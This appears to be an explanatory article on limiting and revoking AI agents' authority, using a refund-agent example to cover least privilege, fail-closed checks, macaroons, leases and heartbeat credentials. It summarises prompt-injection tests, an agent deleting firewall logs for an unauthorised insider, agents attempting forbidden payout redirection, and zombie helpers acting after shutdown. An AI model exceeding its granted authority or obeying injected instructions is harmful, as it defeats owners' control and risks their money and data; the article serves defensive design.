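# Fail-closed design and revocable authority for AI agents

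## What an agent's authority is, and what failing closed means

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. It may read a mailbox, change a database record, run code or send money. To do these things, it needs somebody to give it keys, tools, budgets and permissions. Revocable authority means that whoever gave those permissions can take them back, and that the withdrawal takes effect soon enough to matter. Fail-closed design means that the system around the agent blocks an action whenever it cannot confirm that the permission for it still holds.

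Both ideas come from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data and machines, and both are decades older than AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies them to agents. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

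Suppose an online shop lets an agent pay refunds to customers. Each refund is limited to $100, and the agent draws on a budget of $2,000 per four-hour shift. Two helper agents take some of its cases when messages pile up, and all three together may pay at most six refunds a minute. Refunds wait in a job queue until a background program sends them, one at a time, to an outside payment provider. If the agents pay $100 refunds at the maximum rate, the budget runs out after twenty refunds, which takes three minutes and twenty seconds. Without the budget, the other two limits would let the agents pay out $600 a minute, or $144,000 in a shift. Whether refunds count as a low-risk task therefore depends a good deal on the limits.

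### Authority, grants, approvals and credentials

An agent's authority is everything it is currently able and permitted to read, change or cause through the systems it reaches. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, uses the word in much the same way, for the resources a party may access and the effects it may produce. An effect is a change outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. The refund agent's authority includes reading orders and customers' addresses and writing to the queue, as well as making payments.

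A grant is a recorded decision that gives an agent part of someone's authority under stated limits. Suppose the shop's support manager may refund any order. Her grant gives the agent part of that authority, subject to the $100, $2,000 and six-a-minute limits. An approval is a person's confirmation of one particular action or of a wider grant. If the shop owes a customer $140, the agent has to ask the manager. Her approval covers only that payment, and the $100 limit still applies to the next one. A credential is the key, token or certificate an agent uses to show a service that it holds a grant.

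Credentials and grants are easy to confuse, and confusing them can let an agent do more than it was granted. The key that the payment provider issued to the shop may well work for refunds of any size, because the $100 limit exists only in the shop's records. Zhou and Zhang give a similar case with e-mail. A user permits an assistant to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system correctly records the content and the recipient. But it then issues a credential with general permission to send mail. The mail service can check that credential correctly and still deliver anything to anyone. The limits are enforced only if the service checks them itself or something applies them before the request reaches the service.

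A valid credential also doesn't settle whether an agent may take a given action, because a genuine agent can make a request that nobody entitled to order it has backed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy and delegation allow it. The paper lists five kinds of party whose authority can matter to a single action: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, its helpers, and the service that receives the request.

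Access to a tool is also separate from permission to use it. A tool is a function, such as "issue refund", that the software around the model offers it with a description of how to call it. The list of tools determines what the model can request, not what it is permitted to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an imagined agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The tool worked and the agent's access rights covered deleting the logs, but nobody with the authority to order the deletion had done so. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to do what they could not do themselves.

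### Three principles from 1975

The standard remedies go back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on shared computers. Three of its eight design principles matter most for agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges the job needs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, since a program cannot misuse a privilege it does not have. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine after an incident. The refund agent, for example, needs to read an order to judge a claim, but it does not need to change prices.

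Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because when somebody's authority changes, every remembered result has to be updated. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that if software checks permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker can later exploit a stale "allow". In their hypothetical scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on cached decisions after an attacker has taken over a scheduling component, and the attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario doesn't require a clever model or a new kind of attack.

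Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this default because its mistakes are easier to notice. If a designer leaves an item off a list of permitted actions, the system refuses a legitimate user and somebody soon notices. An omission from a list of prohibited actions lets the request through, and ordinary use may never expose the gap. For example, a list of prohibitions for the refund agent might cover large payments and duplicate payments but omit gift vouchers. A list of permitted actions would have excluded vouchers even if nobody had thought of them.

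Saltzer and Schroeder treated the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They regarded a violation as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design to make sure the trouble is accounted for or unimportant.

### Who decides and who blocks

Designers usually divide checking between two components. The decision service determines whether an action is permitted, and the enforcement point allows or blocks the action accordingly. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), an industry standard for writing and evaluating access rules, calls them the "policy decision point" and the "policy enforcement point". In the shop, the enforcement point might sit between the queue and the payment provider and hold the provider's key, so that agents can reach the provider only through it. Before each payment, it sends the details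 to the decision service, which looks up the grant and the running total for the shift.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft on how delegated permissions go wrong, gives two reasons to separate the decision service from the enforcement point. A separate enforcement point can reject malformed requests before they reach the decision service, which gives attackers less to target. Separate records also let an investigator compare what the decision service decided with what the enforcement point did. The same draft treats a permission that nobody evaluates at the moment of action as a recommendation. By that standard, a line in the agent's instructions telling it never to pay more than $100 is advice, because even if the model nearly always follows it, nothing stops the payment when it does not.

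The division has a price, because the enforcement point can be in good order while the decision service is down, slow or unable to read the data it needs. The OASIS standard provides for some of this by allowing four answers instead of two. Besides "Permit" and "Deny" there is "NotApplicable", for a request that no rule covers, and "Indeterminate", for a check that ran into an error or lacked required information. For a basic enforcement point the standard leaves the behaviour after these last two undefined. It also describes two stricter kinds. A deny-biased enforcement point allows access only on "Permit", and a permit-biased one refuses only on "Deny". For the refund agent the difference looks like this:

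| Answer | Example | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | $60 refund, budget left | pays | pays |
| Deny | $140 refund, no approval | blocks | blocks |
| NotApplicable | gift voucher, no rule about vouchers | blocks | pays |
| Indeterminate | running total unreadable | blocks | pays |

The voucher row is about defaults, and the last row is about failure. A designer has to settle the two separately, because a system can refuse everything its rules don't cover and still approve payments when its database goes down. The enforcement point also needs a rule for when the decision service crashes and returns none of the four answers.

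### Failing closed and failing open

A system fails closed if it refuses an action when it cannot complete the check on that action, and fails open if it lets the action through. Neither is safe in itself. When the power fails, a bank vault should stay locked to prevent theft, even though it may trap a clerk. A fire exit with an electric lock should release so that people can escape a fire, even though it may admit a thief. Locksmiths call a lock that opens on a power failure "fail-safe", whereas Saltzer and Schroeder use the term for refusal.

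A single door can also combine failing open with failing closed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains safe defaults with the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and people inside may use only in an emergency. The choice should therefore be made for each kind of action, because one setting for a whole system will often be wrong for part of it. If the refund agent's running total is unreadable, blocking the payment makes a customer wait but protects the shop's money. But if the shop sends orders to cancel queued refunds through the same broken decision service, and refuses those too, failing closed blocks its means of stopping the refunds.

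The Decentralized Identity Foundation says systems should refuse by default when they cannot complete a check. It allows exceptions, such as emergency access, safety-critical systems and cases where refusing would do more harm than continuing, but asks designers to build them deliberately and justify them. It also claims, without giving figures, that most systems carry on when a check cannot be completed. Whatever the true share, the criticism is fair for systems where nobody decided whether to refuse or continue.

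### Why agents strain older access control

A conventional service follows paths that programmers fixed in advance, so an administrator can work out which permissions those paths need and grant exactly those. Zhou and Zhang attribute much of the difficulty with agents to the lack of a fixed path. An agent decides its steps while it runs, based on text that mixes its owner's instructions with whatever it has read along the way.

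So the plan is incomplete when somebody signs the grant. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally, or fetch a broader set of data and send it to a hosted analysis service. Both plans may produce a good report, but the hosted one discloses more. The extra disclosure comes from the choice of plan, and trimming permissions afterwards does not help because the hosted plan may need all of them. A refund agent faces a similar choice on a smaller scale when it can check whether a parcel arrived late by either looking up one order or exporting the customer's whole history.

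Information an agent reads during a task can properly guide its actions without adding to its authority. If the order database shows that a customer paid $80, the agent should rely on that. But an e-mail claiming that the manager has agreed to $500 is not an approval, even if it is relevant to the case. A conventional program keeps such text separate from its control logic, but a language model receives the text and its instructions in a single stream.

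Retries can also lead to duplicate payments. When a payment request times out, the money may or may not have moved. An ordinary program sends the same request again under the same identifier, and a provider that recognises the identifier pays only once. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan, by changing the details, splitting the request or switching tools. If it replaced one $80 refund with two of $40, the new requests would no longer carry the identifier that marks them as a repeat.

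A person's authority reaches an agent and then its helpers through a sequence of grants called a delegation chain. Each grant can be sound on its own while the chain as a whole allows more than the person authorized. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that hands the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both respect their limit, but together they can buy two. Similarly, if the refund agent and its two helpers each had a separate $2,000 budget, the shop could lose $6,000 in a shift.

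Work can also outlast the process that launched it. Suppose a helper queues a refund at 11:58 and shuts down, and the manager withdraws the grant at noon. The money still goes out at 12:01 unless something checks the grant again as the payment leaves the queue. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted that when access to a file is withdrawn while somebody is using it, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off may be severely disruptive. Human staff can handle some of these cases with common sense. A person who loses authority halfway through a task stops, as the Decentralized Identity Foundation observes, but an agent with no way to refer the matter to somebody keeps going.

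Surapani and colleagues do not claim that the underlying principles are new. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that engineers have long had sound methods for sharing a budget between programs and catching duplicate requests, but they argue that those methods assume a retry repeats the same request and a later step can undo an earlier one. The argument is convincing for retries and the choice of plan, but weaker for queued payments. A job that an agent left behind behaves much like a job from any other program, so the old methods should carry over with little change.

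### Questions for any design

Whoever sets up the refund agent has to answer five questions, preferably before the first payment:

- How much may the agent do? The answer needs a figure for one refund, for the shift and for the minute, and it has to say whether the helpers share those figures or get their own.
- For how long? Permission can lapse by itself at the end of the shift, or it can last until somebody remembers to remove it.
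- Who can end it early? The manager may be asleep or on a plane, and the person on call may not have the right to withdraw her grant.
- Where does the check take place? A check in the agent's own software comes before the queue, and a good deal can change before the money moves. A check at the payment provider comes last, but the provider may have no way to apply the shop's limits.
- What happens when the check fails? With the running total unreadable and customers waiting, the enforcement point will either hold the refunds or pay them blind, and it will do one or the other even if nobody chose.

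## Setting the limits of a grant

The refund agent's three figures cap how much money can leave the shop and how fast. They don't restrict which orders the agent may refund, for what reason, or to whose card. An agent could stay within all three and still send twenty $100 refunds to a stranger.

### What a grant should name

A well-limited grant names the tool, the operation, the resource, the kind of effect, the purpose, the amount and the recipient. Many agents work under something much looser, an OAuth scope. OAuth is the standard web method for letting one application act on a person's account at another service without learning the password. The application gets a token, and the token carries one or more scopes, which are bundles of operations that the service's developers have named. Suppose the payment provider offers a scope called "refunds.write". The table compares it with the grant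 the shop actually means to give:

| | Scope "refunds.write" | The refund agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | anything that can present the token | "issue refund" |
| Operation | create, change or cancel a refund | create a refund |
| Resource | every payment the shop has received | orders with an open complaint |
| Kind of effect | payments, cancellations, changed records | a payment only |
| Purpose | unstated | late, damaged or missing goods |
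| Amount | whatever the provider accepts | $100 each, $2,000 a shift and six a minute, shared by all three agents |
| Recipient | whatever the provider accepts | the card that paid for the order |

OAuth can support finer permissions through an extension called Rich Authorization Requests. If the service supports the extension, an application can ask for structured permissions that include an amount and a payee.

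A program can compare most of these entries directly with a request. Purpose is harder to check, because no field in a payment request proves why the agent is sending it. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a design for limiting delegated authority, the person who starts a session states its objective in words, but the system enforces it through lists of permitted resources and kinds of action. Requiring an open complaint similarly stands in for a direct check of the refund agent's purpose. This requirement blocks refunds on orders that nobody complained about, but not refunds on false complaints.

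Scopes are often broader than the job requires, even where narrower ones exist. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Notion, and found that six requested broader permissions than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading mail, but its permissions covered 50 Gmail operations when 32 would have been enough, and they allowed it to change and delete mail.

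### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in 1988, after an incident with a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there, and the directory also held the billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

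An agent can end up in the compiler's position when somebody else's text supplies the details of its requests. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three restrict which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks whether the agent may use the particular amount or account in a call. Developers can add such a check, and the audit doesn't cover any checks Stripe runs on its own servers.

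Mellafe Zuvic then gave LangChain a fixed request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain let it through to a mock payment system. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own enforcement point, blocked the identical request because the account was not on a verified list. Real models do produce such requests. In a companion test of 27 models, the attacker's instruction was presented as a necessary step in the task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for fifteen flagship models. A shop that handles thousands of complaints has a reason to choose a cheaper model. However, these were attempts in a sandbox, and the group averages are reported without confidence intervals.

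An early version of ScopeGate also had a bug in its money limit that let through "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number". The rule refused only amounts above the ceiling, and any test of whether NaN exceeds, say, $100 comes out false. The repaired rule applies the principle of fail-safe defaults by allowing a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and had none for the billing file. In the shop, each complaint could reach the agent with a token that let it refund only that order. If a customer then wrote "refund my friend's order as well", the agent would have no token for that order. The customer could still talk the agent into an undeserved refund on their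 own order, up to $100.

### Passing on less authority

When the agent hands a case to a helper, the helper should get a smaller grant than the agent's own. This is attenuation, and macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, make it hard to cheat. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add a restriction but from which nobody can remove one. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code, and the code does not reveal the key. The chain from manager to agent to helper works like this:

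1. The shop's decision service holds a secret key K. It creates a token with the identifier "grant 58" and the signature s₀ = HMAC(K, "grant 58"). The token represents the manager's authority to refund any order.
2. The manager's software adds "at most $100" and uses the old signature as the key for a new one: s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $100"). It adds "draw on shift budget 58" in the same way, which gives s₂. The agent receives the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂, but neither s₀ nor s₁.
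3. The agent adds "order 7731 only" and computes s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "order 7731 only"). The helper receives the identifier, all three restrictions and s₃.
4. When the helper asks for a refund, the decision service starts from K and recomputes the chain. If the result equals s₃, nobody has tampered with the list, and the service checks each restriction against the request.

If the helper deletes the last restriction, it needs the matching signature, s₂, which it cannot work out from s₃. If it changes the $100 limit to $500, the signatures no longer match. It can add "at most $500", but every restriction has to hold, so the $100 limit still applies. The agent can also narrow a grant without contacting the decision service, which is useful when it starts helpers often.

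Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it, so the helper must never see the agent's own, wider token. One defence is to bind a token to a key that only its rightful holder has. DPoP, the OAuth standard for this, covers a request's type and address but not its body, where the refund amount would normally be. Silverlock points out this gap in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, and therefore has the enforcement point freeze the complete request, check that copy and send the same copy on.

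Attenuation also guarantees only that authority never grows. An agent that somebody has misled can pass on everything it has. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) deals with this for coding agents by predicting a ceiling for the whole task before the agent has read any files or tool output. The agent proposes a grant for each helper, which must derive from that ceiling. Muruaga takes the calculation away from the agent. Software outside the model combines the parent's scope with the limits of the helper's role:

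S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The helper may use only the resources (R), types of action (A) and classes of data (D) that both sides permit. It may not perform any combination of actions (X) that either side forbids. The implementation gave the expected answer in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps.

A record of who delegated to whom is useful in an investigation, but it does not narrow the authority being delegated. OAuth's Token Exchange standard can list every party in a chain, but Silverlock notes that the server's policy determines whether the new token is narrower than the old one. Zhou and Zhang describe several proposals that go further. Authenticated delegation links the user, the agent and the permitted scope through existing identity protocols. AIP uses signed credentials to tie authority to a specific call. CAPMAS chooses a scope based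 on the meaning of a task, then encodes that scope in a macaroon. If CAPMAS chooses too wide a scope, the macaroon will enforce that scope anyway.

### Why a budget is shared state

A macaroon can carry the restriction "at most $2,000 per shift", but it doesn't record how much has been spent. Suppose $1,900 has been spent and two helpers each have a $100 refund to pay. Helper A checks the balance and finds $100 left. Before A pays, helper B checks and also finds $100. Both pay, and the shift ends $100 over the limit, even though each helper's check was correct when made.

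The error occurs because the budget can change between the check and the payment. To prevent this, each helper sends the database a single indivisible instruction to subtract $100 if at least $100 remains. The database completes one helper's instruction before starting the other's, so the second instruction fails and that helper's payment is not sent. The $100 subtracted by the first instruction is now reserved. It counts as spent when the payment provider confirms the refund, and it returns to the budget if the provider reports a failure. If the request times out, Zhou and Zhang advise recording the outcome as unknown and not assuming that the allowance is still available.

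The shop could avoid the shared counter by splitting the budget, say $1,000 for the main agent and $500 for each helper. Then the sum can't exceed $2,000 whatever the timing. But a busy helper will run out while another has money it doesn't need, and customers will wait for refunds that the total budget could cover. At six refunds a minute, a shared counter is the better choice.

Muruaga proves that a helper's reach never exceeds its parent's, provided the helper starts from the parent's record of how much of the budget has been used. The budgets in the proof measure potential damage instead of dollars, but the accounting is the same. The theorem compares one helper with one parent, but Surapani and colleagues note that delegation among agents often branches. Two helpers that each inherit a remainder of $100 both satisfy the theorem, yet together they could spend $200 unless they also draw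 on a common record. Muruaga's design does update the budget in one step before each action.

### Working out the limits automatically

One person can write the refund agent's grant by hand in an afternoon. But a general assistant may get a new kind of task every few minutes, and nobody will write a grant for each one. Several research systems therefore try to derive a grant's limits from the task.

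MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, selects OAuth scopes for an agent. The agent submits a plan, and a solver looks for the set of scopes that covers every call in the plan and minimises the sum of cost(v) · x(v). Here cost(v) is the number of operations that scope v unlocks, and x(v) is 1 if the solver selects v and 0 if it does not. The right choice isn't obvious even to a careful reader. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations work through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy, and some scope names are misleading about which scope is broader.

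The team tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications and had language models choose scopes for the same plans. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than MiniScope's on average, and those of Qwen3, a smaller open model, allowed more than twice as many. The solver and its checks added 1–6% to the running time. The models were compared against MiniScope's own answer, so they could at best match it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues leave open whether there is only one best answer. Minimizing the number of operations also favors a scope with two ways of deleting mail over one with ten ways of reading it, though the designers allow other measures. But no choice of scopes will limit the refund agent to $100 if the provider's scopes don't specify amounts.

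*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can limit amounts. Its rules cover a tool's name and the values in the call, for example "allow 'issue refund' when the amount is at most 100", and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A logic solver then checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. Progent applies changes at once if they only narrow the permissions, but a change that adds any permission needs approval. Only 6% of the updates in the tests needed approval. Each condition applies to a single call, so the rules can express the $100 limit but not a limit on the total for a shift.

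Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. As a worst case, the team set the system to approve every expansion automatically, so these figures measure how well a language model writes rules, not how well the approval step works. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant to begin with, and Progent reduced its share of successful attacks from 6.8% to 0.5%.

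Researchers disagree about whether a language model should write the rules at all. Mellafe Zuvic argues that it should not, at any stage, because the text that corrupts a request could also corrupt the rule meant to catch it. Shi and colleagues reply in effect that the first rules come from the user's own words, which they assume to be honest, and that the solver catches any later change that widens the rules. That assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant, but it fails for the refund agent if the "task" is a customer's message, since the customer is the person most likely to want a larger refund. The shop should derive its rules from the manager's instructions alone. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing rules by hand for Progent as error-prone.

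Bounded Agents addresses permissions that are harmful only in combination. An agent that may read confidential files and send e-mail outside the company can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system records what the agent has done in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the test didn't depend on whether the model could be tricked into making it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the system reduced the success rate of attacks that send data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroy data and from 90.5% to 12.1% for those that tamper with it. These results come from one independent researcher testing his own system.

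### When nobody knows what the task needs

All of these systems depend on a person or a model to predict what the task requires. If the prediction is too narrow, the agent can't finish. In Muruaga's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave approval. Banking tasks had the largest drop, from 68.8% to 50.0% under the stricter setting. Completion of travel tasks fell by only 4 points.

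Shi and colleagues report that Progent kept the agent about as useful as before. But when Muruaga ran Progent on the newer model with hand-written rules, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, roughly nine and eight percentage points below the unprotected agent. The results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different models and rules. Still, a shop should expect some loss and measure it on its own cases.

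People tolerate overly broad grants because they usually cause no harm, but agents do use the extra permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time. Attackers can use the extra permissions too. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, Muruaga's full set of forbidden combinations stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks still succeeded because each consisted of a single action of a permitted kind. Checks on amounts and recipients are the natural defence against such attacks, but Muruaga leaves them to other tools.

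When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, data theft on InjecAgent rose from zero to 39.9%. Of the 18 attacks that got past the defences on AgentDojo, four exploited a missing pair and fourteen used an action that the rules were not detailed enough to distinguish from the legitimate task. Muruaga says that neither problem is a core limitation. That is fair for the missing pairs, which an author can add. It is less convincing for the other fourteen attacks, because distinguishing them from legitimate tasks takes a more detailed grant, which is harder to write before the work begins.

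An agent can start with a small grant and ask for more when it needs it. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this for scopes. Zhou and Zhang suggest first authorising limited exploration, so the agent can find out what the task needs, and requiring a separate request for any larger permission. This approach suits work that is hard to predict, though each request takes up someone's time.

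Refunds are more predictable, so the shop can learn from past shifts. Silverlock proposes reusable templates for each kind of task, which a policy owner adjusts using the record of earlier runs. If the agent never uses a permission, the owner considers removing it, and if refusals keep causing tasks to fail, the owner considers adding one. Approved changes apply only to future tasks. The owner needs to read the record carefully in both cases, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a rare recovery may need a permission that nobody has used for months.

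## Permissions that expire

A lease is a grant that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. If the refund agent's lease is set to end with each shift, an unrenewed lease expires even if the support manager forgets to withdraw it, or if the network is down and her order doesn't reach the systems that have to act on it.

### Leases

The idea comes from file storage. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a way for workstations to keep local copies of files without using outdated ones. A workstation that fetches a file also gets a lease on it, for example for ten seconds. Until the lease expires, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server, because the server will not change the file without the consent of every leaseholder. After that, the workstation has to check with the server and renew the lease before using the copy again. If a leaseholder has crashed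 or lost its connection, the server waits for that lease to run out before changing the file.

So the server can determine when a lease has ended even if it receives nothing more from the workstation. Likewise, if the refund agent's credential lasts one minute and nobody renews it, the agent can't use it to start a payment after that, whether or not any message gets through. Losing contact has the same result as a withdrawal, so a lease fails closed.

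Waiting also helps after a crash. A restarted server may have lost its list of leases, but Gray and Cheriton point out that it only has to remember the longest term it granted and delay all changes for that long. Likewise, if the shop lost its record of which helpers held credentials, it could stop issuing new ones and wait one minute for the old ones to expire.

Renewing a lease adds network traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a workstation that reads a file R times a second under a lease of t seconds contacts the server for one read in every 1 + Rt. They measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second lease reduces the checking traffic to 1/(1 + 8.64), or about 10% of what it would be with a check on every read. The server's total traffic was then within 5% of its level under a lease that never expired, so longer leases could reduce it only slightly.

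That result depends on frequent use. The refund agents make at most six payments a minute, or one every ten seconds. At that rate a ten-second lease saves only half the checks, so the shop may as well check every payment.

### Heartbeats for groups of agents

If the manager shuts down the main refund agent, its two helpers may carry on with the credentials they already hold. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls such helpers "zombie agents" and proposes a way to stop them without having to reach them. The parent agent sends out a heartbeat, which is a short signed message, at regular intervals. A helper's credential works only in combination with a recent heartbeat from its own parent:

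1. The parent creates a key for the helper and a credential that names the parent's heartbeat key. Every service that will receive requests stores the public half of the heartbeat key in advance.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second interval and sends the result to its helpers.
3. When a helper makes a request, the service replies with a random number. The helper signs that number together with its latest heartbeat.
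4. The service compares the heartbeat's interval number with its own clock and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old. It also checks both signatures and confirms that the heartbeat comes from this helper's parent.

The service needs only a stored key and a clock for this, so the check works even when the network to the rest of the company is down. Once the parent stops, its helpers keep working for at most

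W + Δ + ε

where W is the maximum age of a heartbeat (30 seconds), Δ is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the disagreement between clocks. The extra interval is there because heartbeats carry an interval number instead of an exact time. If the parent signs one at the start of an interval and then stops, that heartbeat stays valid for the rest of the interval and for three more. With matching clocks the limit is 40 seconds, and Deochake measured 39.2.

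Deochake also tried the scheme on real agents. Five workers running on GPT-4o-mini made continuous tool calls until he killed the agent in charge of them. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, they made another 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds he observed, and their tokens had nearly an hour left. With heartbeats set to a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so a full hour would have allowed roughly 14,000. In another test, he told a worker to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It did, but the services refused all ten of its attempts.

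The paper's claimed 90-fold improvement compares the 40-second limit with a one-hour token. Against the five-minute certificates that Deochake also considers, the improvement is 7.5-fold, and one-minute tokens, which anyone can issue, would shrink it further. The real advantages of heartbeats are that helpers can renew without contacting a central server and that stopping one parent stops everything below it. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

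Lost heartbeats can also stop helpers that are doing nothing wrong. In a simulation of 100 helpers, losing one heartbeat in ten caused wrongful refusals in 0.15% of attempts. When Deochake reduced the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10, the figure rose to 1.11%. Under the 30-second setting, a helper can miss three heartbeats in a row, and four losses in a row should happen only about 0.01% of the time, so most of the refusals at that setting probably hit helpers that missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use. A parent could prevent those refusals by handing over a heartbeat with the credential.

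The guarantee holds only if the parent's signing key stays secret and the services check for heartbeats. An attacker who copies the key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, so Deochake keeps it in secure hardware. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts the time limit only under the scheme's assumptions about timing and keys. Deochake suggests giving the underlying token a long life, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats determine when it actually ends. A service that checked only the token's expiry date would keep accepting a zombie's requests for the rest of that period.

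### How short a credential should be

Suppose the manager decides to stop the refund agents just after they have renewed their credentials. If nothing else stops them, the most the shop can lose is

loss = min(B, r × T × m)

where B is the remaining budget, r is the number of refunds per minute, T is the credential's lifetime in minutes and m is the largest refund. The table applies this to the shop. Its last column gives the number of renewals a company with 1,000 agents would have to handle if each agent renewed once per lifetime.

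| Lifetime | Refunds the rate allows | Worst loss, $2,000 left | Worst loss, $500 left | Renewals per second, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 360 | $2,000 | $500 | 0.3 |
| 10 minutes | 60 | $2,000 | $500 | 1.7 |
| 3 min 20 s | 20 | $2,000 | $500 | 5 |
| 1 minute | 6 | $600 | $500 | 17 |

With a ten-minute credential, the rate limit would allow 60 refunds, worth $6,000, but the budget caps the total at $2,000. Shortening the lifetime from one hour to ten minutes therefore doesn't reduce the worst loss. A shorter lifetime reduces it only below B/(r × m), which is three minutes and twenty seconds with a full budget and fifty seconds when $500 is left. Deochake's 40-second limit would allow about four refunds, or $400.

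A faster agent can do more in the same time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a sixty-second delay, which hardly matters with a human user, lets an agent running at 100 operations a second make about 6,000 unauthorised calls. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, concludes that time limits alone are poorly suited to fast agents and suggests limiting the number of operations as well. If a credential is good for only three refunds, the shop can lose at most $300 on it, however fast the agent works. But somebody has to keep count, and all copies of the credential have to share that count, just as the helpers have to share a budget.

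Seventeen renewals a second is a light load for a modern server. The bigger problem is that agents depend on the service that issues the renewals. If it goes down for five minutes, agents with ten-minute credentials have a fair chance of getting through the outage, but every agent with a one-minute credential stops. Renewing early gives some protection but requires more messages. Gray and Cheriton noted that early renewal also removes the wait when a client next needs its lease, but that an idle client then keeps renewing a lease it isn't using. An agent that handles three complaints a night could renew only when one arrives.

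The calculation starts when somebody decides to stop the agent, but much of the damage may happen before then. Deochake says his scheme doesn't detect misbehaviour, so the total exposure is the time it takes to notice a problem plus the time the credentials take to expire. If the manager needs ten minutes to notice that the agents are paying false claims at full speed, they will have spent the budget long before she acts. A one-minute credential is useful mainly where an alarm goes off within a minute or two.

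### Ending a permission with the subtask

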